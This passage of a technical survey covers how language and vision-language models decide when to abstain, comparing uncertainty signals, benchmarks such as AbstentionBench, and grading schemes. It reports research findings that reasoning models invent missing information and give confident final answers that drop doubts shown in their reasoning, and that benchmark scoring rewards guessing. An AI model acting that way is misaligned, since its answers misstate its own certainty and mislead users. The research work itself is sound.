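2. The system picks one of the other options at random, and another model writes a passage about it.
3. The original model answers again with this passage in the prompt, along with a note that it may ignore wrong or irrelevant information.
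4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 for three alternatives, and abstains if the answer changes in a majority of cases.

One of the paper's examples is an accounting question about how much a company owes for utilities on 30 June. The company has a $6,000 bill for 16 May to 15 June, which it pays on 1 July, and an $8,000 bill for 16 June to 15 July, which it pays on 1 August. The right answer is $10,000, the whole first bill and half of the second, but ChatGPT chose $7,000.

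In the self version of COOPERATE, all three reviewers called the $7,000 answer wrong, and two of them proposed $6,000. The judge labeled the answer false, so the system abstained. In the others version, one reviewer proposed $6,000, one contradicted itself and one defended $7,000, and the judge again rejected the answer. In COMPETE, the model read a passage supporting $6,000 and switched to that figure, which counts toward abstaining. All three methods led to the right decision even though no reviewer or passage gave the right answer, so detecting an error can take less knowledge than correcting it.

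The same mechanisms can also fail. When asked who kills Tony in *West Side Story*, the model correctly answered Chino, but two of the three reviewers said it was Bernardo, so the system withheld the correct answer. When asked how long a day lasts on the Moon, the model answered 24 hours. It kept that answer when given a passage supporting 18 years, so this round of COMPETE counted toward accepting an error. COMPETE can therefore also miss errors that the model repeats.

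COOPERATE also costs more than most of the baselines. Its self version takes eight model calls per question, compared with two for self-reflection.

### Four metrics and a trade-off

For each question, the model gives a right answer (A), withholds a right answer (B), gives a wrong answer (C) or withholds a wrong answer (D). Feng and colleagues combine the counts of these outcomes into four metrics. The table gives these metrics for ChatGPT on the 1,000 MMLU test questions. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows what the model would get if it never abstained.

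| Metric | Formula | COMPETE | COOPERATE (self) | Never abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable accuracy | A / (A + C) | 0.947 | 0.841 | 0.70 |
| Effective reliability | (A − C) / all | 0.306 | 0.436 | 0.41 |
| Abstain accuracy | (A + D) / all | 0.602 | 0.726 | 0.70 |
| Abstain F1 | Harmonic mean of D / (B + D) and D / (C + D) | 0.583 | 0.578 | – |

Reliable accuracy is one minus the risk, and it does not measure how many questions the system answers. COMPETE scored 0.947, but the published scores imply that it answered only about 342 of the 1,000 questions, 324 of them correctly. It withheld 278 wrong answers and 380 right ones, so its abstain accuracy was lower than that of a system that never abstains.

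COOPERATE or COMPETE had the highest reliable accuracy in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and task, with an average improvement of 10.1%. The paper also reports a gain of up to 19.3% in abstain accuracy over the strongest baseline, which appears to be a relative gain because no difference in the results table is as large as 19 percentage points. The two methods lead less consistently on abstain accuracy. With ChatGPT, self-consistency beat both on MMLU, at 0.743, and instruction tuning beat them on HellaSwag, by 0.751 to 0.676.

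Comparing methods that answer a similar number of questions is fairer. On MMLU, COOPERATE (self) answered about 64% and instruction tuning about 62%, and their reliable accuracy was almost identical, at 0.841 and 0.840. COOPERATE's advantage here is that it needed no training questions.

Feng and colleagues also tested the methods on questions where a model should always abstain, such as ambiguous ones and ones about elections held after its training data ended. COMPETE abstained most often, but this is weak evidence that it can identify such questions, because with ChatGPT it also abstained on about two thirds of ordinary MMLU questions. On the election questions, the models abstained less often when the election was in Africa or Asia.

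In another experiment, they added a document from a Wikipedia search to each MMLU question. With Mistral-7B, the abstain accuracy of stated confidence dropped from 0.639 to 0.512, while COMPETE's fell only from 0.640 to 0.618. They then tested a system that retrieved a document only if the model abstained at first, and withheld the answer if it abstained again. This reduced the error rate by up to 56.6%.

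### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tests how models behave without any added abstention method. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg, without stating the dog's weight. The questions fall into six scenarios: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the information is out of date, the matter is subjective, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. To get more questions with missing context, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

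The main metric is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Across 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, recall ranged from almost perfect on a small set of questions with unknowable answers to near zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details. Size made almost no difference to average recall among Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The AI judge that labeled the replies agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

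Surprisingly, recall was lower in reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Two such models had 24% lower recall on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Recall fell even on mathematics and science, where the same training had improved accuracy. Raising the reasoning limit of one of the models, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy further, but recall stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. The models often made up the missing information, and in many cases their reasoning expressed doubt that their final answer left out.

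The likely cause is the reward used in reinforcement learning, which, like ordinary grading, favors guessing. The researchers tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on example conversations and on human preferences improved recall in most scenarios, but the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced it. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both kinds of model with little increase in unnecessary abstention. This suggests that part of the problem is that models answer even when they can detect that they should abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this, finding that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem can be solved but their answers do not.

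Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern in newer models from six families, with roughly 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, even with a warning in the prompt that information might be missing, whereas the ordinary versions were better at abstaining. The study's 83 human participants, who had seen examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, recognized the unanswerable ones more reliably than any of the reasoning models did, and spent about as long on them as on the answerable ones. In the models' reasoning, the missing information typically came up within the first quarter, but the reasoning continued.

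The researchers therefore trained four small reasoning models with a reward that penalizes reasoning after the model has determined whether anything is missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, with little loss on answerable questions. But the training questions came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar material. Feng and colleagues saw a drop when they moved instruction tuning to a new dataset.

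### Comparing methods at the same coverage

The trade-off in COMPETE's results is a general problem. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right; the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%.

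They therefore compare methods at equal coverage, and split the risk r at coverage c into its sources:

r(c) = r₀ / c − G_ans − ((1 − c) / c) · G_dis

Here r₀ is the error rate of the original model without abstention. G_ans is the net number of errors the method corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. For COMPETE with ChatGPT on MMLU, r₀ is 0.296, c is 0.342, and G_ans is zero because COMPETE never changes an answer. G_dis is 278 out of 658, or 0.42. Withholding answers at random would give 0.30, so COMPETE did better than chance, but by less than one would expect from its reliable accuracy.

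Zhang and colleagues use the formula to examine methods that train a model to abstain. R-Tuning resembles the instruction tuning in the 2024 comparison. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, and UCPO adjusts the reward during training. The alternative is to use a threshold outside the model to decide when to abstain. The table shows the average risk on three sets of factual questions for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each row compares the methods at the trained model's coverage.

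| Trained method | Risk of the trained method | Original model with a semantic entropy threshold | Model trained only for accuracy, with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

Only TruthRL beat the semantic entropy threshold, and the decomposition shows that it did so by answering more questions correctly, not by choosing better when to abstain. About 84% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy and 59% for plain token probability. Training the model for accuracy alone and then fitting a probe to its hidden states gave a lower average risk than TruthRL, although TruthRL did slightly better on two of the three models. The threshold can also be adjusted, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstention changed its coverage by less than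 five percentage points in eight of nine settings.

Training a model for accuracy can weaken the signals, however. On Llama-3.1-8B, it often substantially lowered the AUROC of token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy. The probe was less affected, partly because the researchers refitted it after training. A threshold that works on one version of a model therefore needs checking after every update.

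Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, show that training can produce adjustable abstention under some conditions. A simple reward with partial credit for abstaining was unstable and could lead a model to abstain on everything. Once that happens, the model almost never tries to solve a problem, so it gets hardly any signal that trying might pay. Their method instead maximizes

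(1 − c) · log P(right) + c · log(1 − P(wrong))

where c, between 0 and 1, sets how important it is to avoid errors. The first term drops steeply as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, which pushes the model to keep trying. They trained one model at five values of c, each with its own instruction, from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. It abstained on nearly three quarters of the problems, and about a third of the answers it did give were still wrong.

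The small open models Moon tested had no such training and barely reacted to the stakes. They did little better when the prompt gave the probability that their answer was right. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

### When agreement misleads

COOPERATE assumes that other models have different gaps, and self-consistency assumes that errors vary. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested both assumptions with 265,000 sampled answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1, OpenAI's 2025 model, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Agreement between 50 samples was a positive but weak sign of correctness in every condition. On the science questions, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini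 was about as accurate overall, but only 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

Some of this agreement comes from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across all orders for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini for only 35%. Multiple-choice comparisons may therefore count a preference for a letter as confidence.

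Models from different companies also share errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases (71%), compared with an expected rate of 38%. The samples are small and a few questions may have faulty answer keys, but the result contrasts with the low overlap that Tan and colleagues found between Llama and Qwen. A second model is useful only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first model's, and developers would have to measure that for each pair.

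Agreement between samples can still be better than the alternatives. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it separated right from wrong answers about twice as finely as stated confidence, but took roughly ten times as much compute. The paper also found that a baseline using only the prompt largely matched hidden-state probes on factual recall, so those probes may mostly detect which questions are hard. *Second Guess* (2026) offers a consistency check that needs less compute and resembles the none-of-the-above baseline. The method adds "I don't know" to the options and abstains if the model's choice changes at all.

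### Frontier models in 2026

Most of the public evidence on the largest current models is about their behavior, not their uncertainty signals. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. A model's score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, reported that even the best models scored slightly above zero. In a 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra was first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 was second with 43.

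Much of that progress may reflect greater knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, so its score of 43 implies that it got about 24% wrong and declined about 9%. When it lacked the right answer, it still guessed more often than it abstained. The latest figures from Artificial Analysis show that knowledge and caution don't always go together. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, but two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, probably because it declines most questions.

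Moon describes a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more often as the reward for abstaining rose. But at rewards of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### What counts as a question to decline

These studies use two standards for when a model should abstain. Feng et al. and Zhang et al. hold that it should abstain whenever its answer would be wrong. AbstentionBench labels each question as one to answer or abstain on, regardless of what the model knows.

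Under the first standard, a model should abstain on the questions it would get wrong, and these differ from model to model. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.70 by never abstaining, and one that is right 20% of the time scores 0.80 by always abstaining. Abstain accuracy therefore depends on how well a model performs on the questions, although Feng and colleagues describe it as independent of that. Their finding that ChatGPT had higher abstain accuracy than Mistral-7B doesn't show that ChatGPT was better at recognizing what it didn't know. The standard works best for comparing methods on the same model, with the same answers and at the same coverage.

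This standard counts any wrong answer as a gap, so it also treats a slip in arithmetic like a missing fact. Knowing that abstention and error go together is also of little help in predicting how often a model will abstain. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones in every combination of model and dataset, yet the overall abstention rate ranged from 6% to 83%.

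Labeling questions as answerable or unanswerable lets researchers compare models and test whether they detect missing information. But as Arora and colleagues point out, AbstentionBench treats every question as one or the other, so a model loses credit for declining a very hard mathematics problem that it can't solve. A model can also do well by recognizing the form of an unanswerable question. For example, it may learn to decline problems that look incomplete because their opening sentences are missing, without getting better at judging whether its answers to complete problems are right.

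## Theoretical reasons why a signal may miss a visual gap

Sampling methods miss errors that a language model repeats in every sample. There is a theoretical reason to expect more such errors when the question is about a picture:

1. The variation that semantic entropy and self-consistency measure comes from drawing the output tokens at random.
2. The vision encoder usually draws nothing at random. *FUSE* describes the standard encoder as deterministic, so a photograph produces the same visual tokens in every run.
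3. If the encoder misreads the photograph, every sample starts from the same misreading.
4. If the misread tokens strongly favor one answer, the samples agree and the signal stays low.

*Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a picture of a bag that a model mistakes for a pouch. Every sampled answer is "pouch", so the entropy is low. After slight changes to the image, the answers include "pouch", "bag" and "pocket".

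Token probability and P(True) have the same weakness, although they don't use sampling, because they depend on the same visual tokens.

### Splitting the entropy

The argument can be written as an equation. Let v be the visual tokens, Y the model's answer and Z the true scene. For a fixed question,

H(Y | v) = H(Y | Z, v) + I(Y; Z | v)

The first term on the right is the variation that would remain if the model knew the scene, for example because the question has several good answers. The second term, the mutual information, is the variation that comes from not knowing the scene.

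In a hypothetical example, a picture is equally likely to show a bag or a pouch, and the model would name the object correctly if given the correct scene. The first term is then 0. If the model assigns each reading a probability of one half, it gives each answer half the time, and the second term, the mutual information, is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the model instead assigns all the probability to "pouch", it has no uncertainty about the scene. The mutual information can't exceed that uncertainty, so the total is 0. Both models are right half the time, but only the first model's signal reflects this.

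Z has to mean the true scene as the model's own probabilities represent it. If Z meant the actual scene, the second term would be 0 for every model, because the actual scene affects the answer only through the visual tokens. Once those are fixed, knowing the scene doesn't help predict which answer the model will draw. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim et al., 2023) describes the same step for ambiguous sentences such as "the fish is ready to eat". Treating the sentence's reading as a hidden variable divides the uncertainty into parts but does not reduce it.

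Entropy can miss a visual gap even when the model is not fully committed to one answer. If the model gives "pouch" a probability of 95%, the entropy is 0.20, but ten samples will all be "pouch" about 60% of the time, giving a measured entropy of 0.

### Do the premises hold?

The second premise holds for the usual design, but not for every design. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) describes an encoder that outputs a mean and a variance for each input, so it can represent uncertainty about an image directly.

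Deterministic tokens also don't guarantee that the answers agree. A text question becomes the same tokens in every run, but semantic entropy still detects many text errors. A blurred label could produce tokens that represent the blur, and a well-calibrated model would then spread its guesses over many dates. It should do so even if the encoder had erased the date completely. The argument therefore depends mainly on the fourth premise, that the tokens favor one answer more strongly than the picture justifies.

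The evidence on that premise is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that semantic entropy distinguished pictures with visual problems from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.85 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.81 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so answers about poor photographs tend to vary more. But a model could still misread many pictures confidently. Huy and colleagues report low semantic entropy on errors where the model had high confidence in the visual tokens.

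The third premise, that the misreading happens in the encoder, is hard to establish. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP, the encoder used in LLaVA, on matching pictures to sentences that named an object. On one part of POPE, a test of whether objects are present, CLIP was right 83.33% of the time and LLaVA 91.33%. The image tokens must therefore contain information that CLIP's matching does not use, so LLaVA may still recover from an apparent encoder error.

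Some errors seem to arise after the encoder. *Revisit What You See* (2025) looked at 190 points where a model writing captions named an object that wasn't in the picture. In 95.8% of these cases, at least one object that was in the picture ranked among the 500 most probable next tokens, out of a vocabulary of 151,665. Some visual information had survived, but the top 500 is a generous cut-off. A token ranked 400th would almost never appear in ten samples, so semantic entropy could still miss the error. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) notes findings that models under-use what their encoders capture and rely on language priors.

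Pictures with two valid readings, such as a drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, can show whether a model preserves ambiguity. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) tested twelve models on 29 such pictures. Most models clearly preferred one reading, although the Idefics models and LLaVA-1.5-13B were more balanced. Versions of BLIP-2 trained on the same images and captions, but built on different language models, had almost opposite preferences for some types of picture, so the choice of reading depends partly on the language model.

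*Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (2026) found features of both readings of a bistable image on the vision side of a model, even though the caption gave only one. It also cites an experiment by Ma and colleagues, who raised InternVL3-2B's accuracy on ambiguous images from 29% to 42% by amplifying the attention heads involved in switching between readings. If the same is true of ordinary photographs, a hidden-state probe might detect ambiguity that the model's answers don't show.

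Other researchers have proposed measuring uncertainty before the model answers. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) scores the encoder's output by a lower bound on the probability of correctly identifying every object in the image. *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Reliability with Uncertainty-Guided Dropout Decoding* (2024) assigns a share of the uncertainty to each visual token.

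### Is this different from text?

Text models also give the same wrong answers consistently. Tan and colleagues suggest that these repeated errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced by supervised training. Neither cause involves an encoder, so the problem may differ between text and images only in degree.

Images differ from text in how much information the tokens can lose. Kalai and colleagues give a similar example in text. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE and K), not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got the right answer by spelling the word out, which was possible because the tokens still identify the word. If an image encoder has averaged away an expiration date, reasoning cannot recover it. This may partly explain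 why extra reasoning helped so little on visual questions in the tests by Kelly and colleagues.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Even a model with a good uncertainty signal may have little reason to abstain, because ordinary grading gives no credit for abstaining and a guess might be right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit.

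They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still scores 1 and an abstention 0, so an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − t) gives p − t, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. The paper gives the penalty as 2, but the break-even point would then be two thirds. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and one that is 70% likely to be right has 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. The rule Moon tested, which gives t points for abstaining, is equivalent, because multiplying all the scores here by (1 − t) and adding t produces it.

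The argument doesn't depend on the type of input, so it also applies to questions about photographs. It does assume that abstaining scores nothing. If a visual test accepts "unanswerable" as the right answer to a question about a blurred label, abstaining earns a point, which weakens the incentive to guess.

A penalty also works only if the model's confidence reflects the gap. In the bag example with t = 0.75, a model that treats both readings as equally likely has a confidence of 0.5, so it should abstain and score 0. A model that treats "pouch" as almost certain has a confidence near 1, so it answers and scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average. Stating the penalty in the prompt gives this second model no reason to abstain, because its confidence is above the threshold. Training with the penalty might lower its confidence on similar pictures through repeated losses, but only if the tokens of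 ambiguous pictures differ from those of clear ones.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why some errors arise before any grading. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by seeing it in the training data. If 20% of the birthday facts in that data appear exactly once, they expect the model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts just after pretraining. Their setup allows for multimodal training data, but this bound is less relevant to most image questions. A model can read a legible date on a package it has never seen, so the date resembles an unknown birthday only when it is illegible.

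### The dispute over two kinds of uncertainty

Theorists disagree about whether the uncertainty in an ambiguous picture is aleatoric (belonging to the data) or epistemic (belonging to the model). If a picture could show either a bag or a pouch, the uncertainty can be called aleatoric because nobody can tell which it is from the picture alone. It can also be called epistemic because it is reducible, since a second photograph could settle the matter.

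Baan and colleagues argue that the usual division confuses where the uncertainty comes from with whether anyone can reduce it. Disagreement between human annotators comes from the data, for example, but clearer guidelines can reduce it. Uncertainty about a model's parameters supposedly shrinks with more data, but developers can't reduce it if their method doesn't represent it.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Suppose a system has ruled out all but two explanations of its data, and one implies that the answer is certainly yes while the other implies that it is certainly no. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining explanations, but close to its minimum if it means the number of explanations still possible. A third definition, based on distance from the training data,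 gives neither result.

They also point out that a conversation can turn one kind of uncertainty into the other. Uncertainty from missing information is reducible as long as a chatbot can ask for that information, as GPT-4V did with the blurred cheese label, and becomes irreducible once the chatbot stops asking.

Measuring the two kinds separately is also difficult. A standard formula splits the entropy of the predictions as the equation above does, but with the model's parameters in place of the scene. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which the two parts had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the parts carried nearly the same information. They accept that the terms are still useful, for instance for choosing training examples, and that a single number is more convenient than a written explanation when a system applies a threshold.

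The division may therefore not matter much when a system can only answer or abstain. The cause of the uncertainty matters more if the system can also ask for a new photograph or a clearer question.

### What entropy shows when a question is ambiguous

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, use a precise version of the division. If p* is the true distribution over answers and p is the model's distribution, then

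CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The left side is the total uncertainty. H(p*) is the aleatoric part, which is 0 when there is only one right answer. The last term is the epistemic part and measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

When a question has only one right answer, the epistemic part is −log p(right answer). High entropy then guarantees that this error is large, because no answer has a high probability. If the model gives two answers 50% each, the error is at least 0.69 whichever answer is right.

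Low entropy comes with a weaker guarantee, since a confident answer can still be wrong. Tomov and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the model's average loss (the average of −log p(right answer)). Suppose 80% of a model's predictions have an entropy of about 0.2 or less, which means that the top answer has a probability of at least 95%. The bound guarantees that about 87% of these confident answers are right if the average loss is 0.3, but only about 50% if it is 1.2. A model that confidently misreads many pictures has a high average loss on image questions, so the guarantee is weakest where the encoder argument gives reason to expect problems.

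When a question has several right answers, even the first guarantee fails. For any distribution a model gives over K answers, there is one true distribution for which the model's error is 0 and another for which it is at least log K. No signal based only on the model's answer probabilities can tell these cases apart. For example, if a model divides its answers between several drugs for type 2 diabetes, the split may reflect either uncertainty or the fact that all of them are in use.

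To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distribution of answers to the questions in two datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, from how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's subject. The table gives the range of concordance across six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Concordance is the chance that a signal correctly orders two questions by the size of the model's error, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

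| Signal | Trivia with one right answer | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sentence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Linear hidden-state probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Disagreement between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

These results are weaker evidence about wrong answers than they seem, because a model can have a large error by this measure without ever being wrong. For a question asking for one princess in *Frozen*, the estimated distribution is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna, so a model that always answers "Elsa" has a large error. *MAQA* (2024) used ordinary AUROC instead, and found that AUROC fell more on questions with several right answers than on questions with ambiguous wording.

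An ambiguous photograph is a different case because it has several possible scenes but only one true one. If half of all such photographs show a bag and half show a pouch, a model that answers "bag" and "pouch" equally often has an epistemic error of 0, but half its answers are wrong. Its high entropy would correctly lead it to abstain. Semantic entropy can therefore be useful for ambiguous photographs, as long as the question has one right answer.

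### Predictions

If the encoder argument is right, wrong answers about images should repeat across samples more often than wrong answers about text. Semantic entropy should lose more AUROC than hidden-state probes when the questions change from text to images. Blurring or covering the part of an image needed to answer the question should often leave the entropy unchanged. Sampling answers from slightly altered copies of an image should also reveal errors that resampling from the original does not.

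Other experiments could show where the evidence goes missing:

| Experiment | If the encoder loses the evidence | If the language model fails to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on the visual tokens to identify the true scene | Close to chance | Well above chance |
| Adapt a different language model to the same visual tokens | Still has to guess | Can correct some errors |
| Amplify internal features linked to the other reading | Little or no gain in accuracy | Accuracy can improve |

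If the incentive argument is right, penalties for wrong answers should increase abstention on both text and images when the model's confidence is low. Stating the penalty in the prompt should make almost no difference when the model is confident in a misreading.

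## Comparisons of the same methods on image questions

Researchers began testing abstention on image questions when models still picked their answers from a fixed list. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) measured how many questions four such models could answer at 1% risk on VQA v2, a large collection of questions about everyday photographs with ten human answers per question. The models got about 65% to 70% of the questions right. With a threshold on the probability of the chosen answer, they could answer only about 6% to 7.5% at 1% risk. Ranking all right answers above wrong ones would have allowed 60% to 66%.

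Whitehead and colleagues then trained a selector, a small network that predicts how accurate an answer is from the model's internal representations of the image, the question and the answer. It more than doubled the coverage of CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four models. A selector that used only the image or only the question allowed almost no answers at 1% risk, so the useful information came from combining the two. Higher accuracy did not guarantee higher coverage. CLIP-ViL was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than ViLBERT, but with plain answer probabilities it could answer slightly fewer questions at 1% risk.

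In the later paper *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2026) learn a mean and a variance for each of a model's weights, instead of the single value that ordinary training finds. They then run every question through 64 sets of weights drawn from the resulting distribution. The confidence score is μ − σ, where μ is the average probability of the top answer across the runs and σ is its standard deviation. An answer that averages 0.90 scores 0.88 if σ is 0.02 and 0.70 if σ is 0.20. The weights that process the image vary too, so the model's internal representation of the image should change slightly from run to run, which does not happen when a standard model resamples its answer.

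| Model and signal | Accuracy | Coverage at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL, answer probability | 70.0% | 6.83% |
| CLIP-ViL, trained selector | 70.0% | 15.66% |
| BEiT-3 large, answer probability | 78.6% | 32.15% |
| BEiT-3 large, variational training, one run | 79.0% | 35.35% |
| BEiT-3 large, variational training, 64 runs | 78.9% | 37.05% |

BEiT-3 reaches 32.15% with ordinary training and the simplest signal, so most of the improvement since 2022 comes from the stronger model. Averaging three ordinarily trained copies of BEiT-3 reached 36.95%, almost the same as the variational method. Wieczorek and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is still far below the optimum, which at such a low risk is close to the model's accuracy. When they mixed in harder questions from another dataset, accuracy and coverage fell for every training method.

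### Twelve models and three lengths of answer

Current vision-language models write free text, so researchers can apply the text signals to them directly. Seifi and colleagues did this with twelve open models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used no additional training, and grouped the test questions by the length of the expected answer:

- The short-answer sets were ScienceQA (2,017 school science questions) and MMMU (825 college-level questions), both multiple choice, and MM-Vet (218 questions with free-form answers).
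- The sentence-length set was FSVQA200, a sample of 200 questions that call for a full sentence.
- The long-answer sets were LLaVA-Bench (60 questions) and MM-Vet again, this time with an instruction to answer in detail.

GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference and labeled it right or wrong. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the twelve models. "Maximum entropy" is the highest token entropy in the answer.

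| Signal | Short | Sentence | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Maximum entropy at T = 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Maximum entropy at T = 1 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

All of these text methods give wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones more often than chance. The best method depends on answer length. On short answers, token entropy nearly matches kernel language entropy, using 2 runs of the model instead of 11. P(True) does best on sentences, and kernel language entropy is narrowly best on long answers.

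### Why entropy needs a higher temperature

On short answers, the AUROC of maximum entropy rises from 0.62 to 0.75 when the model computes the entropy in a second run at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the entropy is close to zero almost everywhere.

Small differences near zero could still rank the answers correctly, though, so much of the problem probably comes from a cut-off in the sampling procedure. At each step, the procedure keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 90%, discards the rest, and only then computes the entropy. With two candidate tokens at T = 0.1, the first reaches 90% when its logit is only about 0.22 higher than the second's. The second is then discarded, and the entropy is exactly 0. At T = 1, the lead has to be about 2.2. The low temperature therefore gives many right and wrong answers the same entropy of zero.

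### Why the samples agree

Semantic entropy has a similar problem on multiple-choice questions. Ten samples at T = 1 contained on average only 1.4 distinct answers on ScienceQA and 2.3 on MMMU, so many of the scores are 0. On each of the other sets, the samples averaged more than five distinct meanings.

Token entropy can be informative even when all the samples agree. One model was asked which letter on a map marked ancient Egypt and chose the wrong one. Its ten samples all agreed, but its maximum token entropy was 0.42. If the uncertainty was between two letters, their probabilities were about 85% and 15%, and ten samples would all agree about one time in five. Token entropy and semantic entropy can also both miss an error. Both were zero when Qwen3-VL-32B gave the wrong answer about whether a door in a picture was made of wool or metal. When the model then judged its own answer, it gave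 almost no probability to "true".

These results are weak evidence for the theory that a fixed misreading in the vision encoder makes samples agree. Multiple-choice questions allow few different answers, and the models got 85% of the ScienceQA questions right, so the samples would often agree anyway. If the theory is right, slightly altered copies of an image should reveal errors that ordinary resampling misses. Seifi and colleagues tried this on part of their data by blurring the images to different degrees, and the AUROC of semantic entropy stayed at 0.67. But blurring removes detail, and other changes might be better at shifting a model from one reading of an image to another.

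### Sentences and long answers

Seifi and colleagues suggest that P(True) works well on sentences because each one states a single fact, which one verdict can cover. If so, P(True) should be less useful on long answers, which make many claims, but its AUROC is 0.72 on both. Their explanation fits token entropy better, because the most uncertain token in a long answer often has little to do with whether the answer is right.

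The sentence results also rest on only 200 questions, some of which have no clear answer. For example, the reference answer to "Is the cat mad?" is yes, so a model that disagrees is marked wrong. A signal can score well on such questions by detecting that they are matters of opinion, even if it can't detect when a model has misread a picture.

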